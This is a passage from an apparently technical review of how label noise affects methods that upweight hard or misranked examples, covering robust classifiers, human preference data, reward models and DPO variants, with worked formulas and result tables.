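| CelebA | 5, 10, 25, 50 | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Coloured digits | 1, 3, 20, 30 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 89.5% | 88.8% |
| CivilComments | 1, 3, 6, 10 | 81.0% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 54.4% |

The formula fits this pattern well. For a first model that is nearly always right, the threshold is 9 at a flip rate of 10%, so λ = 5 is still safe. At 20% the threshold drops to 4, which is below every value available for Waterbirds and CelebA, and RAD failed on both. For the coloured digits and CivilComments, tuning could choose a λ of 1 or 3, and RAD held up much better. The formula doesn't explain all the results, because the datasets also differ in difficulty and class balance. CivilComments still lost 23 points between flip rates of 20% and 30%, although λ = 1 would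 have avoided any reversal.

Another method, SELF, uses the original network as the first model. It takes the misclassified examples with the highest loss, balances their classes and continues training the last layer on these examples alone, so λ is in effect infinite. The original network had learned from clean labels, so on noisy data the examples with the highest loss would mostly be those with wrong labels. On Waterbirds, SELF's worst-group accuracy fell from 92.8% to 7.6% at a flip rate of 10%, and to 0.7% at 30%. On CelebA it fell only to about 60%, probably because tuning selected two examples and very small updates, which would have left the network almost unchanged.

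Making the first model robust to noise does not solve the problem, because its predictions still differ from the wrong labels. Stromberg and colleagues trained RAD's first model with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. Its error set included the minority examples at every noise level, but it also included more mislabelled majority examples as the noise increased. At a flip rate of 20%, worst-group accuracy was 46.5% on CelebA, compared with 0% for ordinary RAD, and 47.2% on the coloured digits, compared with 89.5% for ordinary RAD.

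Repairing the labels first worked much better. Stromberg and colleagues replaced each label with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space, then ran RAD with weights of 10 or more. At a flip rate of 30%, worst-group accuracy was 86.9% on Waterbirds and 79.5% on CelebA. Large weights did little harm once most labels were right, which is good evidence that the flips had caused the collapse.

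This repair relied on features from a network trained on clean labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that it helps much less when noise affects the whole training process, and less still when the wrong labels are concentrated in minority groups.

Weights that don't depend on a model's disagreement with the label can be much less sensitive to label noise. When Stromberg and colleagues weighted examples by group size, using the true backgrounds, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 91.6% to 84.8% with 30% of labels flipped. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports only a slight loss of worst-group accuracy with up to 40% of labels flipped. Its method chooses the weights using a separate set of examples with clean labels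 and known groups.

### When the models memorise labels

The formula assumes that the first-pass model's ranking contradicts every wrong label on a pair it would otherwise rank correctly. If the model has memorised some of those labels, its ranking matches them, so those pairs stay out of the error set and count only once. With a flip rate of 10% and λ = 50, the first model would have to memorise about 84% of the flips to prevent a reversal.

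That seems a lot for the JTT experiment on Waterbirds, where a strong penalty on large parameters made memorisation difficult. Oh and colleagues also chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, so they may have picked a version from before the reversal was complete. Either effect could help explain why JTT did better at 10% noise than the formula predicts.

JTT stops training its first model early so that the conflicting examples stay in the error set, but most of the wrong labels stay there too. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) explains that networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, and that a long initial phase of training leads them to overfit the wrong ones.

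Training for longer removes useful pairs from the error set along with the mislabelled ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small set of neurons is critical for memorising minority examples, and that accuracy on minority groups is high on training data but poor on new data. A conflicting pair can therefore leave the error set before the model has learned to judge others like it.

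Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives a way to find examples that a network has fitted individually rather than classified by the shortcut, even after the loss has stopped distinguishing them. A fixed disturbance to the input changes the fully trained network's prediction far more often on these examples than on the others. Rebalancing the Waterbirds training data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. But a network would also have to fit a wrong label individually, so its predictions on mislabelled examples would probably change just as often.

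The calculation also changes if the final model can memorise, fitting each pair separately. Every pair is then its own kind, with a single label that either agrees or disagrees with the first model. Training can satisfy all the labels at once, so λ no longer determines which response wins on the training pairs. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that repeating correctly labelled minority examples doesn't add new ones, so it can't fix a decision boundary that is wrong because the group has too few distinct examples.

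With single-pass training, most wrong labels that a good first-pass model could recognise would stay in its error set. The formula may therefore describe reward models better than it describes image classifiers trained for many passes.

### When the final model has limited capacity

A model with limited capacity can't always give each kind of pair its own margin. Suppose that the final model in the 10,000-pair example can judge quality but has no access to length. It has to learn a single bonus for the better response:

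log[(5,600 + 2,400λ) / (600 + 1,400λ)]

The bonus is 1.39 at λ = 1 and 0.80 at λ = 6. It doesn't fall below 0.54 however large λ becomes, because correct labels outnumber flips in the error set. This model can't penalise length, which is how the flexible model reversed the aligned pairs.

That protection disappears when the first-pass model is good enough. If it ranks 90% of pairs correctly, its error set contains 1,800 flipped labels and only 800 correct ones, and the quality-only model's ranking reverses at λ = 7. Learning the reversed ranking takes no extra capacity, because the model only has to change the sign of its scores. This may be why even RAD's linear classifier failed so badly.

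Reward models have another constraint, because they score each response separately. Suppose the first-pass model ranks A above B and B above C, and the data include all three comparisons. The formula would subtract log λ from each margin. But the A–C margin must equal the sum of the A–B and B–C margins, so subtracting log λ from each of those two subtracts 2 log λ from the A–C margin. The final model cannot make all three reductions exactly, so some margins will shrink by more than log λ and others by less. The comparisons can therefore reverse at different weights even if their labels have the same flip rate.

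## How many hard pairs in human preference data are mislabelled or disputed?

The weight at which upweighting reverses correct rankings depends on the flip rate. This rate can't be measured directly from a preference dataset, which contains only the recorded labels. A common substitute is the rate at which two annotators pick the same response, which gives a first estimate of the flip rate if every disagreement comes from a mistake.

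### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that every annotator picks the worse one with probability η, whatever the pair and whatever the other annotators do. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = (1 − η)² + η²

Solving for η gives

η = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two early measurements. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Three papers from 2026 cover other kinds of judgement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. In *DramaGrow*, five raters compared multi-episode dramas. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared the same chatbot answers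 twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices.

| Judgements compared | Source | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowd workers | Wang and colleagues | 63% | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's training labellers | Wang and colleagues | 73% | 0.16 |
| Two readers of persuasive arguments | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56% | 0.33 |
| Two raters of dramas | *DramaGrow* | 76–78% | 0.13–0.14 |
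| The same person, three days apart | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% | 0.20 |

The drama figure is calculated from the published vote counts and is approximate because raters could also answer that a pair was hard to distinguish.

Upweighting starts to reverse correct rankings at a λ of about 5 if the flip rate is 0.16, and at about 3 if it is 0.25. The 0.25 is uncertain because the formula assumes that researchers and crowd workers make mistakes equally often. If the researchers were always right, the crowd workers' flip rate would be 0.37.

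Taking the majority vote of several annotators per pair lowers the flip rate. With η = 0.16, the majority of three independent annotators would be wrong on about 7% of pairs. But *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that moderately consistent preference ratings require at least three or four raters. Even with about nine raters, ratings of text fell just short of the usual threshold for good consistency.

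Some datasets have much higher published agreement because their makers removed disagreements before measuring it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements on each of more than 40,000 pairs, using a scale that ran from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". They kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. The remaining data has a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.890. This statistic is 0 when annotators agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

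Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated the same statistic without removing disagreements. It was 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3. A filtered version of HelpSteer2 has a κ of 0.878. The two HelpSteer2 figures use different rating scales, but a gap this large suggests that filtering explains much of the high published agreement.

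### Why one flip rate does not fit every pair

The formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. The drama study provides a test of this assumption because five people judged every pair. The middle column below shows roughly how 96 pairs would divide if each rater had a flip rate of 0.135 on every pair.

| Votes on a pair | Expected with uniform errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
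| All five agree | 46 | 54 |
| Four agree | 36 | 20 |
| Three or fewer agree | 13 | 22 |

The raters were unanimous on more pairs than uniform noise would produce, and they split more evenly on some of the others. A lone dissenter was much rarer. The sample is small, and 30 of the pairs involved deliberate interventions that may have made some choices unusually clear, but the pattern is what one would expect if noise is concentrated in the close pairs.

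Very different datasets can therefore have the same agreement rate. Agreement of 73% could mean that annotators guess at random on 54% of pairs and never err on the other 46%. If the guessed pairs do have a better response, 27% of all labels are wrong, compared with 16% under uniform noise, but if they don't, no label is wrong. On the guessed pairs, any λ above 1 would make the final model prefer the response that the first-pass model ranked lower, whereas no λ would do harm on the clear pairs.

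If annotators err independently and are right at least half the time on every pair, uniform noise gives the lowest average flip rate compatible with a given level of agreement. Shared mistakes make the formula underestimate the flip rate even more. When two hurried annotators both choose the longer response for its length, they agree, so their mistake doesn't lower the measured agreement.

Several other results point to close pairs as the main source of noise. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate low agreement with two summaries that received 11 votes each, and use agreement to measure how difficult a comparison is. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested this with corrections of ungrammatical text. Four people reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs where three language models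 had been unanimous, but on only 38% of the pairs where the models had split.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found many more near-identical responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, than in other datasets. Randomly flipping labels in HH-RLHF also pushed a reward model's predictions towards 50% sooner than in the other datasets, which may mean that its labels were already noisier. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) accounts for flipped labels in the training loss and lets the probability of a flip depend on the content of the pair.

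According to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with others more often, while re-reading was more common among those who agreed.

People also show indecision when they repeat a choice. In the three-day test, they chose the same response again in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had called it much better, and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance. The overall figure of 68% is more informative, because people are unlikely to have changed their values in three days. Some who changed their answer may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the other response, but either way the first label was a poor record of a stable preference.

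### What annotators disagree about

Differences between people account for much of the remaining disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, so these disputes were not simply close calls.

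They then developed a list of causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
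| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or made-up claims in a response | 14% | 24% |

One of their examples asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other 53, and neither length is a mistake. Another example asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a type of database). The chatbot describes itself in one response and shows a command prompt in the other, and the request allows both readings.

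Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their evidence is weaker than the table may suggest. Three of them labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately on the causes, with a κ of about 0.6. Their list of causes also has no category for annotator error. If an annotator misread the question or clicked the wrong button, someone labelling the cause could still attribute the disagreement to length or format, since most pairs differ in one or the other.

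Length is the most common cause of dispute in both datasets and also the best-known shortcut, which is a problem for any method that relies on a first-pass model's errors. When a model that favours long answers misranks a pair, the shorter response is the one labelled as better, and careful people may well disagree about which is better. So some pairs that look like shortcut conflicts will be disputes about how much detail an answer needs.

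Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether every label records a preference at all. They draw on survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, and gave different answers when asked again. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- The annotator has no preference and answers only to complete the task.
- The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the context.
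- The answer reflects a fault in the measurement, such as annotators interpreting "helpful" in different ways.
- The annotator has a genuine preference, which may be strong or weak.

Repeating a question can expose the first two kinds, but it won't expose an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because their answers will be consistent. In two datasets of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistencies were systematic rather than random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These were ratings of single items, so the effect on preference pairs could be larger or smaller.

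A reward model's margin, the difference between its scores for the two responses, is a weak sign of whether annotators disagreed about a pair. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, using labels combined across annotators. Its average margin was 1.57 points on pairs with high agreement and 1.22 on disputed pairs. On the disputed pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, it was 1.34. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators had called a tie, a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 76% of being preferred. A label that contradicts the model's ranking on such a pair has a high loss, although the label and the ranking may both be reasonable. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) found that reward models perform worse on the types of prompt where annotators disagree most.

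### What relabelling finds among misranked pairs

A flip rate and a reward model's accuracy together give a rough estimate of what share of misranked pairs have wrong labels. Suppose a model matches 70% of the labels on new pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the flips. If 16% of labels are flipped, about 42% of the pairs it misranks are mislabelled, and if 25% are flipped, the share is 75%. The agreement figures therefore don't determine whether wrong labels account for a minority or a large majority of the misranked pairs.

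Relabelling the pairs is a more direct way to measure how many are mislabelled or disputed. For *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their margins. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average margin, even though all ten models had trained on them. They then sorted the validation pairs by average margin and had GPT-4 choose the better response in each.

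| Group of 500 validation pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the recorded label |
|---|---|
| Lowest margins | 16.4% |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest margins | 95.6% |

GPT-4 thus contradicted about five in six of the labels that the reward models contradicted most strongly. Its agreement with the labels rose with the margin, so agreement for misranked pairs as a whole should lie between 16% and 54%. For pairs with margins near zero, the labels looked almost random, as expected for close or disputed pairs.

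Wang and colleagues also split the training data into ten equal parts by margin and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, models trained on the two lowest parts did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two got about half the pairs right. Flipping the labels in the two lowest parts improved the results, which the team took as confirmation that many of those labels had been wrong.

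A shared shortcut could produce the same results even if the labels were correct. If the ten models favour long answers, the pairs they misrank most will tend to be those where the shorter response is labelled as better. A new model trained only on these pairs would learn to favour short answers and fail on the majority of pairs, where the longer answer is labelled as better. Singhal and colleagues note that models like GPT-4 also tend to prefer longer outputs, so GPT-4 could reject correct labels for the same reason. The 16.4% is good evidence that the two kinds of model agree with each other against the annotators, but weaker evidence of how often the annotators were wrong.

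*RLTHF* (2025) found a smaller benefit from flipping every misranked label. The team trained a reward model on all the human labels and flipped those it contradicted, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a set of summary comparisons. They then trained language models on the pairs with DPO. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. The team infer that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. The small gain on TL;DR would be consistent with only slightly more than half of the misranked labels being wrong, though a judge that shared the reward model's biases would also favour the flipped labels.

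Careful human relabelling provides the best evidence that ordinary annotation leaves real mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people recheck public preference pairs under three conditions and trained a reward model on each resulting dataset. The scores below are averages over several benchmarks. Before the new data was added, the average was 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
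|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a way to run code | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Most of the gain came when annotators could check facts and code. When they couldn't, the task resembled ordinary annotation, so many ordinary labels probably contain errors that a quick search would expose. However, the benchmarks include several tests of factual or technical correctness, so they would show little benefit from settling matters of taste. Liu and colleagues also got consistent gains from flipping labels that their checks rejected. Most of the 14 million pairs they rejected never had human labels, so that number isn't a human error rate.

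### When length is the easiest thing to learn

If most labels in a dataset are noisy, disputed or hard to predict, a reward model may learn to prefer longer responses because few other features help it predict the labels. Singhal and colleagues argued this in 2023 from experiments with Llama-7B, a small and now old language model. In the three datasets they used, choosing the longer response matches 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, which contains human choices between long answers to questions; 59.6% in Stack, where upvotes on a technical forum determine the labels; and 63.1% in RLCD, where the labels are machine-generated.

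They trained each reward model for five passes and recorded every pair's margin after each pass except the first. The mean margin measures how strongly the model favours the response labelled as better, and the variance measures how much the margin changes between passes. Plotting one against the other is known as dataset cartography. Most pairs had a mean close to zero and a low variance, so the models had made little progress on most of their training data.

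Among the few pairs with large margins, the response labelled as preferred was nearly always the longer one when the model agreed with the label and the shorter one when it disagreed. An error set restricted to the most negative margins would therefore consist largely of pairs in which the shorter response was labelled as preferred, but the experiment doesn't show how many of those labels were right.

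Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the data:

- Length balancing removes pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer response wins as often as the shorter one.
- Confidence-based truncation keeps half of the pairs, chosen by mean margin.
- Data augmentation adds 25% more pairs. In each new pair, a response that lost its original comparison counts as better than a winning response to a different prompt, which teaches the model to value relevance.

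The exact rule for truncation is unclear. The paper gives the condition as c < θ₁ and c > θ₂, where c is a pair's mean margin, but it also reports using θ₁ < θ₂ to keep a central subset, and no value of c can meet the condition with the thresholds in that order. The rule used was probably θ₂ < c < θ₁, which does keep the centre. This removes both the easiest pairs and the most confidently misranked ones, so it is nearly the opposite of upweighting hard pairs.

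The table gives accuracy on test pairs, followed by the correlation between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length balancing | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Confidence-based truncation | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Data augmentation | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

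On WebGPT, balancing removed the model's preference for length, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with about 1,600 test pairs. This suggests that the standard model had learned little apart from length. It was also only about 6 points more accurate than always choosing the longer answer.

The WebGPT labels were not necessarily random. Balancing also discarded data, although with the longer answer preferred in 55.7% of pairs, it need not remove much more than a tenth of them. Data augmentation kept the original labels and reached 62.5% accuracy while halving the correlation with length, so a model can probably learn more from those labels than the balanced one did. On Stack, the balanced model reached 61.9% accuracy without favouring length. If longer WebGPT answers are often more informative, balancing removes some real evidence of quality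 along with the shortcut.

Noise also caps these scores. At a flip rate of 0.16, a perfect reward model would match only 84% of the labels, and at 0.25, only 75%. The standard model on WebGPT scored well below both, so wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain its poor accuracy.

Reward models trained on hard data don't always learn to prefer longer responses. One that Singhal and colleagues trained on judgements of harmlessness reached only 68% accuracy, yet its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Short refusals are often harmless, so the easiest pattern to learn from those judgements favours shorter responses.

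The length bias carried over strongly into the language models. After reinforcement learning with the standard WebGPT reward model, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Rewarding length alone worked about as well as the learned reward models. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with about 58%, 58% and 63% for the learned rewards. DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets.

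Changing the data helped most on Stack, where answers from the balanced and augmented versions beat those from standard training in 57% and 58% of comparisons. Truncation did worse than standard training on both Stack and WebGPT, winning 44% of comparisons.

Moving to a 13-billion-parameter model raised the reward models' accuracy only slightly, so Singhal and colleagues doubted that size was the main obstacle. Later results with better data fit that view. Liu and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with an earlier one of the same size and family on RM-Bench, which varies style separately from correctness. Accuracy rose from 49.3% to 86.5% where style favours the wrong answer, and from 74.2% to 95.0% where style is equal. The new model had 26 million curated pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of cleaner labels from that of more data. In an earlier test,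 however, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, which suggests that quantity alone was not enough.

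## What happened when preference training gave hard pairs more weight, or less?

Noisy and disputed labels make upweighting a model's errors unpromising for human preference data. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, either by running JTT on human preferences between texts or by retraining a reward model on the pairs it forgets, though one may have gone unnoticed. The closest positive result comes from reward models that judge answers to questions about images. Studies of DPO, which trains the language model itself on preference pairs, have mostly given hard pairs less weight instead.

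### A twin that cannot see the image

A multimodal reward model scores an answer to a question about an image. It should check the answer against the image, but the text alone may be enough to predict the label. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in three datasets. For each dataset, they trained a reward model based on InternVL2-8B, an open model that reads images and text. They also trained a second model from the same starting parameters on the same pairs, but without the images.

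| Training data | How the labels arise | Accuracy on the same dataset, with images | Accuracy on the same dataset, text-only twin | Accuracy on the other two datasets, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V, a language model that reads images, judges four answers per prompt | 87.1% | 85.4% | 79.3% |
| POVID | The makers insert false details into good answers | 100.0% | 99.5% | 53.9% |
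| RLHF-V | People correct the errors in a model's answers | 87.0% | 85.5% | 71.3% |

All these accuracies are for held-out pairs. Removing the images lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average when the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. The models with images did much worse on the other two datasets, where the text cues are different. The POVID model matched every label in its own test set but only 47.8% of those in RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing.

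Length is only one of the text cues. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of the RLHF-V pairs, 59.8% of the VLFeedback pairs and 31.5% of the POVID pairs. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the twins' accuracy fell only slightly. They traced another cue in POVID to the way its makers inserted false details. The insertions often added description unrelated to the question, so the models learned that such description marks a bad answer.

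The remedy uses the twin to find pairs on which the text is not enough. Both models train at the same time, and the training procedure multiplies the main model's loss on each pair by the relative weight from LfF, with the text-only twin in place of the biased model:

W = L_twin / (L_twin + L_main)

The procedure treats W as a fixed number at each update, so training can't lower the main model's loss by changing W. The twin isn't needed after training.

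The twin never receives the image, so it can train with the ordinary loss, unlike LfF's biased model. Li and colleagues also trained for a single pass, so they had only one measurement from each model for each weight. Their results suggest that relative weights can work on the short schedule that many reward models use.

The weights are also mild. Let ρ be the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes. If each model's loss matches the uncertainty that remains given its inputs, then

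W ≈ 1 / (2 − ρ)

W is one half when the image adds nothing and 1 when it determines the label, so pairs that depend on the image count twice as much. Individual losses vary more than this, but a twofold difference is far smaller than JTT's weights of 6 to 100. A random label, which neither model can predict, gets a weight of only one half.

### What the extra weight achieved

The 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose 10.4 points on the unfamiliar datasets, from 68.1% to 78.5%. It fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on the familiar ones, as expected when a model stops using a cue that still works there. Smaller models also improved on the unfamiliar datasets, by 6.8 points with 4 billion parameters and 6.4 with 2 billion.

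Li and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from relying less on text cues. They split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only twin ranked correctly and pairs that it misranked. The standard reward models were on average 39.5 points more accurate on the first group than on the second. The reweighted models had a smaller gap in all six combinations of training and test data, so they did rely less on the text cues.

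A reward model is meant to pick good answers, and best-of-64 selection tests this more directly. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, the reward model chose one, and GPT-4o graded it. The table gives the grades with the standard reward model, then with the reweighted one. MM-Vet tests a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness, and MMHal-V tests whether answers stay faithful to the image.

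| Reward model's training data | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

The reweighted model did better than the standard model in all nine comparisons, although some differences were very small. Selection by the reweighted model always gave better answers than no selection, while selection by the standard model gave worse answers than no selection in three cases.

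### Why ordinary preference data would be a harder test

These results depend on someone knowing where the shortcut enters. The twin does not distinguish good reasons in the text from bad ones, so the method would also reduce the weight of a pair that can legitimately be judged from the text alone, such as one where an answer contradicts itself. That matters little when the aim is to make the model use the image, but in text-only data the shortcut and the real evidence of quality are both in the text.

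Li and colleagues suggest replacing the twin with a different restricted model for each shortcut, such as one that sees only the background of an image. For length, this would be a model that sees only the two word counts. They did not test other versions, and a developer would need to name each shortcut in advance.

A mild shortcut also makes the twin's weights differ less between pairs that follow the shortcut and pairs that go against it. Suppose that the longer response wins 60% of the time and that the main model has a loss of 0.3 on every pair. A length-only twin would learn to give the longer response a probability of 60%. Its loss would be 0.51 when the label favours the longer response and 0.92 when it favours the shorter one, giving weights of 0.63 and 0.75. The second kind of pair would get only 1.2 times the weight of the first, but balancing the two would take a factor of 1.5.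 If the longer response won 95% of the time, the weights would be 0.15 and 0.91, a ratio of about 6. The text cues in the three image datasets predict 85% to 99.5% of the labels, so they are much closer to the 95% case.

The labels in all three datasets also differ from ordinary human choices between two answers. GPT-4V labelled VLFeedback, and in the other two the better answer is the one without an error that the makers inserted, or the one that a person has corrected. The standard models matched 87% to 100% of the labels on new pairs, so random label flips must be fairly rare, though GPT-4V may make systematic mistakes that a model can learn to predict. The experiment is good evidence that giving more weight to pairs that conflict with the shortcut can improve a reward model when labels are fairly clean and the shortcut is strong and known, but it doesn't test the method on labels as noisy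 as those in human preference data.

### How DPO differs from reward modelling

DPO uses the same loss as a reward model, −log σ(m), but defines the margin by the language model's own probabilities. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to a response y, and let π_ref(y) be its probability under a frozen copy from before training. If A is the preferred response and B the other one, the margin is

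m = β log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B) / π_ref(B)]

where β is a constant. The gradient weight is again 1 − σ(m), so DPO also emphasises misranked pairs. But raising the margin now changes what the model writes. The margin can even rise while A becomes less likely, as long as B's probability falls faster. Researchers call a fall in the probability of both responses likelihood displacement. A separate reward model doesn't have this problem because it produces scores, not text.

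Studies of DPO usually judge the trained model by its answers rather than its accuracy on preference pairs. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts that are more demanding, and gives a win rate against an older version of GPT-4.

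### Giving misranked pairs slightly less weight

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, start from earlier research which found that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model misranks, despite the emphasis it puts on them. Their method reduces that emphasis. If p = σ(m) is the probability of the recorded label, the loss becomes

−p^γ log p

The factor p^γ is close to 1 for a pair with a large positive margin and approaches zero as the margin becomes very negative. They set γ to 0.05. For comparison, they tried the opposite change, multiplying the loss by (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1, which emphasizes misranked pairs more than DPO does. Differentiating the three losses gives these gradient weights.

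| Margin m | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Opposite version, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

FocalPO thus changes DPO less than its description suggests. Liu and colleagues say it shifts the focus to pairs the model already ranks correctly, but a pair with a margin of −2 still has 6 times the gradient weight of a pair with a margin of +2, compared with 7.4 times in DPO. The weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, so a worse misranking reduces a pair's weight only below that margin.

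They tested FocalPO on two models. They trained Mistral-Base on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged answers from several language models, and Llama-3-Instruct on its own answers, which a reward model called ArmoRM judged. The table also includes SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the frozen copy and adjusts for length.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
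|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct, DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, FocalPO | 54.7% | 49.8% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-Base, DPO | 20.6% | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 21.5% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| Mistral-Base, FocalPO | 22.5% | 20.1% | 17.1% |

FocalPO beat DPO on every measure, but only the gain in length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-Instruct is large. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points, and several of the other gains are smaller than that.

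The opposite version did worse than DPO, which is the most direct evidence against upweighting misranked pairs in preference training. But the increase in weight was large. The opposite version gives the pair at −2 about 36 times the gradient weight of the pair at +2, nearly five times DPO's ratio, whereas FocalPO lowers DPO's ratio by less than a fifth. The experiment doesn't show whether an increase as small as FocalPO's decrease would also have done harm.

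### Dropping the hardest half

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed hard pairs. They defined a pair's difficulty by its learned step, the point in training after which its margin stays above 0.4. They measured this on pairs outside the training data, so the order of the training data couldn't determine the result. In 40 runs with four models and different samples of the data, 300 test pairs reached their learned steps in much the same order.

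Tracking the learned step of every pair would take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues used the loss on held-out pairs instead. Their method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

1. Split the dataset into random halves, train a DPO model on each half and use it to score the other half. Do this three times with new splits.
2. Average the three losses for each pair and rank the pairs.
3. Train the final model on the pairs with the lowest losses, from easiest to hardest. For UltraFeedback, this means the easiest 50%.

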